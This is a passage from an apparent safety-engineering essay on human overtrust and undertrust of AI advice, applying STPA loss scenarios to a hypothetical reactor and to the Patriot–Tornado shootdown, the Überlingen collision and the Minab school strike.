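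Whether undertrust is more common than overtrust can depend on whether we compare the number of errors or the error rates. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right. An operator who ignores 4% of the right ones and follows 60% of the wrong ones will ignore 38 right recommendations and follow 30 wrong ones. This operator makes more undertrust errors, even though the overtrust rate is much higher. As a model improves, operators have more right recommendations to ignore and fewer wrong ones to follow, so the balance of errors can shift even if their behaviour doesn't change. The evidence does not support a general claim that either error is more common.

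### The rising cost of ignoring good advice

A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 gives a sense of how many correct diagnoses could be lost by ignoring a strong model. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the main results. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

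On the hard cases, a physician who ignored the system would make 47 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 than one who always accepted its answer. With a weaker system that was right half the time, the difference would be 14.

The chance that an override is right also falls. In 100 hard cases, the system is right in 83 and the physician in 36, so both must be right in at least 19. The physician alone is therefore right in at most 17 cases, and if it is 17, the system alone is right in 64. So when only one of them is right, it is the system at least 79% of the time. With the weaker system, this minimum would be 58%. A physician can still do better by overriding selectively, but needs good reasons specific to the case.

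A habit of scepticism can therefore become undertrust if the model improves and the operator doesn't change. Someone who learned to dismiss a model when it was often wrong may go on dismissing its much better successor, as the clinician in the VA scenario distrusted later alerts because earlier ones had been bad. The operator cannot be expected to know that the model has improved unless somebody shows them its new record.

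These calculations apply to a hospital only if the test cases resemble its patients. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticised an earlier version of the study, in which the system scored 85.5% and 21 physicians scored 20%. They objected that the physicians had no access to textbooks or colleagues, and thought the sample too small for broad conclusions. The 2026 results address the objection about textbooks, since references raised the physicians' score by 14 points and closed less than a quarter of the gap. They do not address the objection about colleagues, and TechCrunch, cited in the Korean report, objected that specialists or teams, not generalists, would normally handle cases this hard.

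Published case reports also favour unusual diseases, so a test made up of them shows little about how often a system would suggest a rare disease for a patient with a common one. False alarms of this kind could lead physicians to ignore the system. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and there is supporting evidence from another model. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a separate study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency department cases.

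The Microsoft study compared the system with physicians working without it, so it measures how much good advice could help but not how much of it physicians would accept. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers could record what physicians thought before they saw the system's answer and what they did afterwards.

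## Why a competent operator takes the unsafe action

An operator who lets an overheating reactor run usually has a reason that seemed good at the time. In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst looks for that reason and writes it up as a loss scenario. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, has the analyst ask why the controller would make this decision. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, expects the answer to show why the decision was reasonable, so "the operator was careless" is an incomplete answer.

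### Four places for the cause

Thomas sorts loss scenarios into four classes. Classes 1 and 2 cover the causes of an unsafe command, and classes 3 and 4 cover the reasons a safe command does not take effect. The table applies the classes to a reactor that overheats after the model correctly recommended stopping the feed.

| Class | Location of the cause | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller behaviour | The operator sees the warning but lets the feed run |
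| 2 | Feedback path | A display fault hides the warning, so the operator lets the feed run |
| 3 | Control path | The operator presses "stop", but the command never reaches the valve |
| 4 | Controlled process | The feed stops, but the material already in the reactor keeps heating up |

In classes 3 and 4, the operator did the right thing. The plant's log might still show a warning followed by a rising temperature, and a hasty investigator could conclude that the operator ignored the model. Thomas reports that the formal classes make the analysis more repeatable and often reveal unknown flaws, but take longer to teach.

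When an operator has other sources of information besides the AI's advice, the same unsafe action can fit class 1 or class 2. Suppose the model gives a false warning, the gauges correctly read normal, and the operator stops the feed. An analyst who starts from the model's output would conclude that the feedback was wrong (class 2), and the obvious remedy is to reduce false warnings. But the gauges gave correct feedback, so the analyst could also treat this as class 1 and ask why the operator believed the model instead. The analysis should include both scenarios, because a team that wrote only the class 2 version would try to fix the problem only by improving the model.

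### Models of the person in control

STPA originally gave analysts little help with human behaviour. France (2017), in *Engineering for humans*, extended it to explain why unsafe behaviour can seem appropriate to the person involved. Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021), in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, summarise the extension as three questions:

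- How did the operator choose which action to perform?
- What does the operator know or believe about the system?
- How did the operator come to know or believe it?

The operator's beliefs can concern the current state of the process, how it behaves, or its surroundings. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) used an early form of this model to study cars that park themselves. In one unsafe control action, the computer does not react to an obstacle and the driver does not brake. The driver may not realise that the system has switched itself off, may expect it to brake, or may not know about the obstacle. Even a driver who knows that the system is on, that it has not reacted and that something is in the way might not brake. They may be waiting for the computer to act, or may not know that they can brake while it is parking.

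Green and colleagues compared four designs. In the simplest, the computer only steered, while in the most automated it also braked, changed gear, accelerated and watched for obstacles. Automating more of the task did not reduce the number of unsafe control actions the driver could take, which was 42 in the simplest design and 44 in the most automated. The computer's rose from 5 to 28. These are counts of possible errors and do not measure risk.

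Harrington extends France's work to managers and organisations. In this model, controllers have responsibilities and goals. They notice and interpret information, use it to update a mental model, and decide what to do. Goals affect people roughly as modes affect machines. A vending machine responds differently to the same button depending on whether someone has paid. An operator may respond differently to the same warning depending on whether they are trying to prevent an accident, meet a production target or avoid a reprimand.

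Phillips and colleagues object that people do not control a process with an internal algorithm, as technology does. People also act to find out what is happening, and their beliefs affect what they look for. The objection weakens the case for treating the diagrams as a theory of the mind more than the case for using them as a checklist.

### Filling in the templates

Harrington's thesis contains 113 scenario templates with blanks for details such as the controller, the input and the action. They draw on human factors research and describe what could happen, not how often it does. Three of them, in condensed form, fit the reactor well.

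| Template | Scenario at the reactor | Question for the designers |
|---|---|---|
| CONTROLLER must verify INPUT but rarely meets an error, so skips the check to save time | The operator is supposed to read the gauges while the model is silent, but has never caught a miss and stops looking (UCA-1) | Would anyone notice if the checks stopped? |
| CONTROLLER does not believe INPUT, because it indicates something rare and nothing else supports it | The model detects overheating before the gauges move, and the operator dismisses the warning (UCA-2) | What evidence could the model show with a warning? |
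| CONTROLLER knows an action is needed but wrongly believes PEER has already taken it | During a shift change, each operator thinks the other has stopped the feed (UCA-2) | Does the display show whether the feed has stopped? |

The early warning looks wrong because the model detects the problem before the gauges show it, which is the model's main advantage. Designers need to know how far the gauges lag behind the reactor. If the lag is longer than the time available to act, an operator who waits for the gauges to confirm a warning will always stop the feed too late. The shift-change scenario has nothing to do with trust, since both operators believe the warning.

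### A gauge that shares the model's sensor

Checking a recommendation can make things worse if the check is not independent. One of Harrington's templates describes a controller who thinks several inputs come from different sources when an error in one means an error in the others. At the reactor, a single temperature sensor might supply both the model and the gauge. If the sensor reads too low, the model makes no recommendation and the gauge looks normal.

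Suppose the operator notices a smell that is 1,000 times as likely if the reactor is overheating as if it is normal. With the invented figures used earlier, the odds of overheating are now about 1 to 20, even though the model has given no warning. That is well above the threshold of 1 to 100, so the operator should stop the feed. But first they check the gauge, and it reads normal.

Suppose also that a gauge with its own sensor would read normal in 98% of normal episodes and 5% of overheating ones. A normal reading would then reduce the odds of overheating to about 1 to 380, and the operator could reasonably let the feed run. If the gauge only repeats the misleading reading that the model used, it adds no evidence and the odds stay at about 1 to 20. An operator who does not know that the gauge and the model share a sensor will take the normal reading as independent evidence, let the feed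 run and commit UCA-1.

Calling this overtrust in the model would be unfair, because the operator did look for other evidence. Designers need to ask which displays share a sensor, a cable or a calibration with the model, and whether operators can tell. A sensor that reads too high would cause the opposite error, because the gauge would appear to confirm a false warning (UCA-3).

### An update that moves the errors

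Suppose the model used to give most of its false warnings during startup, and operators learned to discount them. An update fixes the false warnings but makes the model more likely to miss overheating during steady running. The test report shows fewer errors overall.

An operator who still discounts startup warnings may now ignore a correct one (UCA-2). The same operator may still rely on the absence of warnings during steady running and let the reactor overheat (UCA-1). Both mistakes come from beliefs that were true before the update. Harrington also has a template for this case, in which the system changes but the controller's mental model does not.

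Before an update goes live, operators need to know in which situations the updated AI makes errors, and an overall accuracy figure does not show this. They may also need practice, because knowing that startup warnings have become reliable does not immediately undo a habit of dismissing them.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

Suppose that operators may refuse any recommendation but must write a justification each time. The model gives a warning to stop the feed, but the gauges read normal and a colleague beside the reactor confirms the temperature with a separate thermometer. The operator has good grounds to let the feed run, but would have to write a justification that managers could use against them if the decision turned out to be wrong. Stopping the feed requires no explanation, so the operator stops it (UCA-3).

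The rule also discourages an operator who suspects overheating from stopping the feed when the model has given no warning. Stopping it would again count as disagreeing with the model, so the operator may wait for more evidence and act too late or not at all. Caseworkers who use Avola may face similar pressure.

Managers would learn from the reports why operators overrode the model, but not why they followed it when it was wrong. The designers should therefore ask whether disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing, and what managers do with the reasons they collect.

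Asking for a response to every recommendation could create a different problem. In Harrington's example, hospital managers require clinicians to acknowledge every laboratory result within an hour. To avoid a reprimand, clinicians may get into the habit of acknowledging results before properly evaluating them.

Pressure can also push operators to ignore the model. If managers call safety the top priority but reward only uptime, an operator may let the feed run after a correct warning (UCA-2). Because so few warnings are right, operators who ignore them will nearly always appear to have made the right decision. Operators' response to the next correct warning may therefore depend partly on what happens to someone who stops the feed for a false one.

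### Does "automation bias" explain anything?

An investigator might attribute several of these actions to automation bias. There is a simple argument that this only gives the action a name:

1. An explanation must identify something other than the action that helped to bring it about.
2. Automation bias is a tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence.
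3. After an accident, the only evidence of this tendency is usually that the operator followed the output without checking.
4. "The operator followed the output because of automation bias" therefore says little more than that the operator followed the output without checking.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since otherwise any description of an event would explain it. The second is a definition, but it gives the label some content because a tendency is more than a single act. Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile means that a light knock was enough to break it. Similarly, attributing an action to automation bias implies that the operator would have looked harder without the model's output, and it rules out causes such as a shared sensor or a rule that punishes refusal.

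The third premise is true of most accidents but not of experiments. Skitka and her colleagues compared participants with and without an automated aid in flight simulations, which gave independent evidence that the aid changed people's behaviour. An investigator of a single accident seldom has such a comparison and cannot observe what the same operator would have done without the model. Automation bias can therefore help to explain why a group does worse with advice, but in a single case the term usually only labels the error without explaining it.

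Even when "automation bias" is the correct label, designers cannot tell from it what to change. One operator may skip a check because years of checking have found nothing, and another because ten alarms are sounding at once. Both may show automation bias, but they need different remedies. Hiding the recommendation until the operator has recorded a judgement could work for more than one cause, but it would not help an operator who has stopped watching the reactor between warnings.

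Leveson and Thomas give the example of an automatic brake that does not engage because it has not received a touchdown signal. They treat the scenario as unfinished until it explains why the signal was missing. Analysts could likewise treat a scenario that ends with "because of automation bias" as unfinished until it explains why the bias occurred. *Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* similarly describes "human error" as a limited explanation and an inadequate basis for improving safety.

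### Checks that lapse

An analysis may describe a new plant correctly but become wrong as the plant's operators learn. If an operator at the reactor checks the gauges once in every silent episode, about one check in 19,600 will reveal a case that the model missed. At 1,000 episodes a year, that is one case in about 20 years. Each skipped check saves a little time and almost never has a visible consequence.

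One of Harrington's templates describes a controller who stops verifying an input because earlier checks never changed a decision. In another, a controller reduces a safety margin further because nothing went wrong the last time. Often an accident is the only sign that people have taken such a shortcut too far. A plant that relies on these checks needs some other way to find out whether operators still do them.

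Operators are less likely to skip a check after a warning, because most warnings at this reactor are false and a check often changes the decision. The same operator could therefore check warnings carefully but skip checks when no warning appears, and an audit of responses to warnings alone would miss the problem.

### Loss of skill

An operator who leaves monitoring to a model may also become worse at it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool to mark polyps on the screen. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months or so before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

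The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

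The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used the tool, so other changes during those months could have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with the tool. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time the endoscopist spends examining the bowel while withdrawing the instrument. Shorter examinations could have lowered detection.

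With the tool on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than their unaided rate before it arrived. Such tools usually increase detection in trials, so the different patients or the heavier caseload may have lowered detection on all days. The endoscopists' own searching may also have got worse, with the tool making up for only part of the loss.

Three months also seems a short time for people with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on the tool left endoscopists less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. The remedies would differ, because attention might recover after a few unaided sessions while a lost skill would probably need retraining. The study cannot separate these explanations, and Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials.

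The evidence is strong enough to justify a scenario but not to predict the size of the effect at a reactor. In the scenario, the model is switched off for maintenance and the operator misses overheating that they would have recognised a year earlier. The plant would need to determine how much unaided practice operators need to stay able to do the job, and how to measure that ability before they need it.

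### Trust that collapses after an error

Trust can also fall suddenly. Suppose the model misses a case of overheating that the whole shift sees. A week later it gives a correct warning, and the operator ignores it (UCA-2). Harrington has a template for a controller who distrusts an input because it was recently inaccurate, and algorithm aversion could make the distrust worse.

Some loss of trust after a miss is reasonable. Suppose the operator thought there was a 1% chance that the model had deteriorated and now caught only half of overheating cases instead of 95%. A miss is ten times as likely from the deteriorated model, so seeing one should raise the operator's estimate from 1% to about 9%.

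But a miss is mainly a reason to distrust the model when it gives no warning. If the model caught only half of all cases, overheating would be ten times as likely in the absence of a warning as before. A warning would still put the odds of overheating at about 1 to 40, above the threshold for stopping the feed. The operator should therefore watch the gauges more closely and keep acting on the warnings. People may not separate their trust in warnings from their trust in the absence of one. Among the drone pilots, distrust caused by false alarms seemed to spread to periods when the system gave no warning.

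Operators who are told only that "the model failed last week" may start to distrust everything it does. The plant should consider giving a more specific description, such as "the model missed a slow temperature rise, and its warnings are as reliable as before," so that operators know what to watch for.

### Scenarios that nobody foresaw

Many of these scenarios depend on events after the design is finished, such as an update or a new bonus scheme. Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that STPA assumes analysts can largely identify hazardous scenarios at design time. Harel considers this unrealistic when AI components change their behaviour, circumstances keep shifting, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables.

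Analysts do not need to predict every event in detail. They can foresee that the model will be updated without knowing which update will change where it makes errors. One remedy may also address many scenarios. Phillips and colleagues studied a Dutch port where truck drivers ignored signs that diverted them from closed terminals. Using France's questions, they found more than 400 scenarios, then designed 29 measures that together would help avoid them all.

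Their study also supports Harel's objection. When they reconsidered one of the drivers' actions using a different model of cognition, they found reasons for it that they had missed the first time. Drivers might ignore the signs because earlier signs had been wrong, or because they wanted to see for themselves whether the terminal was closed. The researchers had interviewed port managers but not yet the drivers, so even their list of 400 scenarios lacked reasons that a driver might have given.

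The better reply to Harel is to continue the analysis while the system is in use. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that analysts can also apply the method to deployed systems. At the reactor, each scenario points to an assumption the plant can test, such as that the gauge has its own sensor or that operators still check it. The plant should revisit the affected scenarios after a model update, a replaced sensor or a new reporting rule. Somebody needs to have this job, or it may go undone, as the review of overrides did at the VA.

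Harel proposes that systems continuously check their own operating assumptions and switch to a restricted, safer mode when these no longer hold. Harel acknowledges that the proposal still needs empirical validation. Such a system would also have trouble detecting when operators gradually stop checking recommendations. While the model is right, an operator who checks every recommendation leaves the same record of stops and starts as one who checks none, so the plant would have to monitor the checking itself.

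## Three events that test the distinction

Investigators of a real accident have to infer what the operator believed from incomplete records, already knowing how the accident ended, whereas an analyst can simply decide what the operator of an invented reactor believed. Official inquiries into the first two events here point to causes that neither "overtrust" nor "undertrust" describes, though all three events look at first like plain cases of one or the other. The Pentagon has not published its findings on the third.

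### A Patriot battery and a British Tornado

In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. The software applied criteria that people had programmed and did not use machine learning.

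The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

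In the control structure, the crew controlled the launch and received the symbol and the IFF result as feedback. Commanders controlled the crew through rules of engagement that allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. Battalion headquarters would normally have given the crew a wider picture of the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

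The unsafe control action was "the crew launches a missile while the track is a friendly aircraft". The crew launched because they believed an enemy missile was about to hit them.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the Patriot case as a commission error. The crew did have the result of a check, the unanswered IFF query, although that label suggests a failure to check. But the software had already counted the missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The same fault therefore helped to produce the wrong classification and then appeared to confirm it. A gauge that shares a sensor with the reactor's model could mislead an operator in the same way.

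Whether the crew trusted the classification too much depends on how reliable it was and how much harm a mistaken launch does. At the reactor, a needless stop does little harm compared with a miss, but a needless launch kills friendly airmen. If their deaths are about as bad as losing the battery's own crew, firing makes sense only when the track is more likely than not to be a missile. The classification may well have fallen short of that standard. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. But the Board's summary gives no error rate that would confirm this.

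The crew had little chance to discover any of this. Their training had covered generic threats, not false alarms, and according to the summary, Patriot crews learn to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They also followed their rules of engagement. The action was unsafe, but the crew's trust mostly fitted the evidence they had. The overtrust was in the doctrine, and the people who wrote it had far more time to consider it than the crew did.

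*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found no negligence. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the RAF Board's findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame". The Board listed eight contributory factors, and only one, firing doctrine and training, directly concerns how far crews trust the system. Another was that planners routed returning aircraft without allowing for the batteries' positions.

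The Register (2004) quotes a description of the crew as "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions", whereas the Board called them fully trained. More training is the remedy if the crew were inexperienced, but if they were already fully trained, more of the same training would produce more crews who act the same way.

Teaching crews to distrust the system would not be a safe remedy either. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's use of Patriot with the US Navy's use of AEGIS, a ship-based combat system, and describe a case in which a bias against the automation caused the harm. They conclude that organisations can build a bias for or against automation into their procedures, even with similar technology.

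### Two advisers over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, recorded 71 deaths in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). More than 40 of the Tupolev's passengers were schoolchildren.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that gives pilots instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning. The units on two aircraft coordinate, so one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend".

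According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, both aircraft were following valid clearances from air traffic control when they came into conflict. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend at about the same time as their TCAS issued a command to climb. One crew member pointed out that the system said "climb", and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev descended, and so did the Boeing, whose crew were following a "descend" command from their own TCAS. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb faster.

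In the control structure, the controller had authority over both aircraft, each crew flew its own aircraft, and TCAS advised the crews, but the controller could not see that advice. The Tupolev crew's unsafe control action was to descend while the Boeing was descending towards the same altitude. They apparently believed that the controller's instruction would keep the aircraft apart. The instruction was itself an unsafe control action, because it sent the Tupolev down just as TCAS was sending the Boeing down.

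Either TCAS or the controller alone would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed away from the descending Boeing. Without TCAS on either aircraft, the Tupolev would have descended below the Boeing, which would have stayed level. The Boeing's crew promptly followed correct advice from TCAS but still died because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead.

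The Tupolev crew did not follow a correct TCAS recommendation, which is consistent with undertrust, but their cockpit exchange does not show that they thought TCAS less reliable than it was. They may have thought it very reliable and still believed that a controller's instruction took priority. That would be a flaw in their decision rule, and trusting TCAS more would not have corrected it.

The rules did not settle whether TCAS or the controller had priority. According to the Aviation Safety Network, one of the systemic causes the BFU identified was that the regulations on TCAS were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently.

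The Boeing's crew followed TCAS under the same international rules, but they had no contrary instruction from the controller, so their obedience does not show what they would have done with one. A later near-collision, on which Swiss investigators reported in 2013, is a better comparison. One crew began to follow the TCAS advisory, then switched to the controller's instructions, and the aircraft passed within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. The tendency to follow a human controller over TCAS was evidently not limited to one crew.

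Flight International reports that the controller had also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at two o'clock, to the right, when it was at about ten o'clock, to the left. A crew who noticed the mismatch might have trusted the controller less, or they might equally have concluded that there was a second aircraft that only the controller could see.

Undertrust remains possible, but an investigator would need some evidence of what the crew thought of TCAS before that night, or of what they would have done if the controller had stayed silent. The inquiry documented that the crew had two sources of advice, TCAS and the controller, and that the rules did not settle which took priority. This explains the crew's action without assuming undertrust. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* reported the cause as primarily human error, which leaves out those rules.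 It also leaves out the Swiss air navigation company's practice of letting one controller work alone at night while the other rested, which management had tolerated for years.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software.

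The most detailed public findings come from a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, including this one. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that the school building "was the intended point of impact". A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the lower floor, and shortly afterwards a second munition hit the upper floor, where children had moved.

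The mission's chair told the Council that the mission had no access to Iran and that further investigation was needed (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). The mission's finding about the point of impact rules out a stray missile, but it does not show what Maven had displayed or that anyone involved knew the building was a school.

The Pentagon's investigation could answer those questions. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, said in October that the report had been nearly finished for months. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not released it by 26 November. Until it does, accounts of the decision rest largely on what officials have told reporters.

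These accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. SpaceWar carried a news agency report in March that the school building had once been part of the neighbouring Iranian base. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of a US press report, adds that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

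The accounts differ on what Maven did. Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers created the target coordinates. The report summarised by 凤凰网 says that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent data. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site. In the opinion of the retired general David Petraeus, a person made the final decision.

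| If this account is right | Maven's part | Diagnosis to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Officers set the coordinates from old data | Possibly none in choosing the target | Bad data, with no AI advice to overtrust |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | It gave no warning | Omission error, if Maven was meant to warn |
| Maven recommended the site and a person approved it | It gave a wrong recommendation | Commission error, if the approver could have checked |

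More than one row could be true, because officers might have entered the coordinates years ago and Maven might have offered them as a target in February.

The middle row depends on whether Maven was meant to detect outdated records. Palantir denies that there is any evidence its software was at fault, and a spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. If Maven had no such function, the lack of a warning was not a recommendation, and staff would have been relying on a safeguard that did not exist. An investigator would then want to know who had told them it existed. If Maven did have the function, the lack of a warning was a miss, and Palantir's denial would be harder to accept.

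The press reports that O'Connor summarises also cite ignored warnings as a cause. If a warning reached the person who approved the strike, and that person preferred Maven's output, the case for overtrust would be strong. If the only warning was the note from 2019, it may never have reached anyone who could act on it. If it did not, the loss scenario would be classed as a broken feedback path, and the decision-maker's trust in Maven would be irrelevant.

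An analyst can already identify the loss and write down the unsafe control action, "commanders approve a strike on the building while it is in use as a school". This action is the same in every row of the table because it depends on how the building is used, not on what anyone believes. The analyst can treat each row as a possible loss scenario and check other targeting systems for the same weakness without waiting for the Pentagon.

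To establish overtrust, an analyst would need to know what Maven showed, what its users had been told about it, what other information they could access and how long they had. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked in parallel and prepared targets in advance, so the pace of the campaign does not show how long users had. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an exceedingly small window to review intelligence, but gave no figure. An analyst also cannot infer Maven's error rate from one wrong target.

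Headlines have gone further than the evidence. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) names only the AI system in its headline, but it summarises the unreleased review as finding that reliance on Maven contributed alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

Responsibility can be assigned without first establishing whether the operator trusted the AI too much or too little. Human Rights Watch argues that the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions even if nobody meant to hit a school. That duty would apply whether the error began with Maven, an old database or an officer.

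### Judging operators once the outcome is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the closely related tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. Both make it easy to conclude after an accident that trust was misplaced.

One finding from the Patriot inquiry can mislead in this way. The Board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Designers can use this finding, but it is unfair to criticize the crew for not waiting. They could not know that the path would change, and if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

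If it had been a real missile, the crew would have seen the same symbol, again received no IFF reply and fired within the same minute. Their commanders would probably have praised their quick reactions and their confidence in the equipment. A crew who held their fire and lost the battery would have faced questions about why they ignored a clear warning. The same conduct would look like overtrust or good training depending only on whether the missile was real, which the crew could not see.

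The Überlingen case can be reversed in the same way. If the Tupolev's crew had climbed against the controller's instruction and hit a third aircraft, investigators might well have asked why the crew put a machine's advice above that of the controller responsible for the airspace.

Accident investigations make the problem worse because they examine only the decisions that ended badly. Suppose that crews fire on 100 tracks that the system classifies as missiles, and that 98 are missiles and two are friendly aircraft. Investigators examine the two and find that both crews trusted the classification. The other 98 crews trusted it too, but nobody investigates a successful defence. Trust in the system would appear in every accident file, but it would not distinguish the crews who were wrong from those who were right. To judge the decision fairly, an investigator also needs some of the successful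 cases, preferably with the outcomes hidden.

Despite hindsight bias, these organisations can still be criticised on the basis of what they knew, or could easily have found out, when they had time to act on it. Analysts noticed the change at the school in Minab seven years before the strike. The satellite images do look more decisive to someone who already knows what the building was, and a person reviewing one target among a thousand might not have thought to look for them. Whoever set Patriot's classification criteria had access to what was known about the threat from Iraq, and the practice of leaving one controller alone at night had gone on for years before the collision.

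Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. The Register recounts that on 2 April 2003, less than two weeks after the loss of the Tornado, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Whatever caused the second loss, the people in charge of the Patriot batteries now had direct evidence that a battery could mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, which made the doctrine of trusting the system harder to defend than it had been in March.

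## Measures that constrain both errors

An analyst turns an unsafe control action into a constraint by negating it. The *STPA Handbook* calls the result a controller constraint, a behaviour the controller must satisfy to prevent the unsafe action. For example, if it is unsafe for an automatic brake to engage during a normal take-off, the brake must not engage then. If engaging too late after touchdown is unsafe, the brake must engage within a set number of seconds of touchdown.

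UCA-2 and UCA-3 are just as easy to negate:

- The operator must stop the feed while the reactor is overheating and the model recommends stopping.
- The operator must not stop the feed while the temperature is normal and the model recommends stopping.

Both constraints are correct, but an operator who has only the model's warning cannot satisfy both. Which one applies depends on the reactor's true state, which the operator is trying to find out. For the brake, the handbook identifies what the controller needs to know, then what feedback would provide it. A brake that must engage on landing needs a signal that the aircraft has landed, so engineers might add a switch that detects weight on the wheels. The designers must likewise give the reactor's operator a way to tell a correct warning from a false one.

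### Why vigilance is not a constraint

Nobody can test the requirement "the operator shall remain vigilant", because it does not specify what the operator must do or how often. After an accident, any missed sign would count as a breach. People are often tempted to write this requirement for UCA-1, in which the reactor overheats and the model gives no warning.

Operators told to monitor an AI closely cannot do so for long. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) describes humans as very poor monitors, who lose alertness when they watch a system without actively controlling it. A reliable system makes this worse because operators seldom need to intervene. Even a fully attentive operator could not detect a sensor fault if their only gauge used the same faulty sensor as the model.

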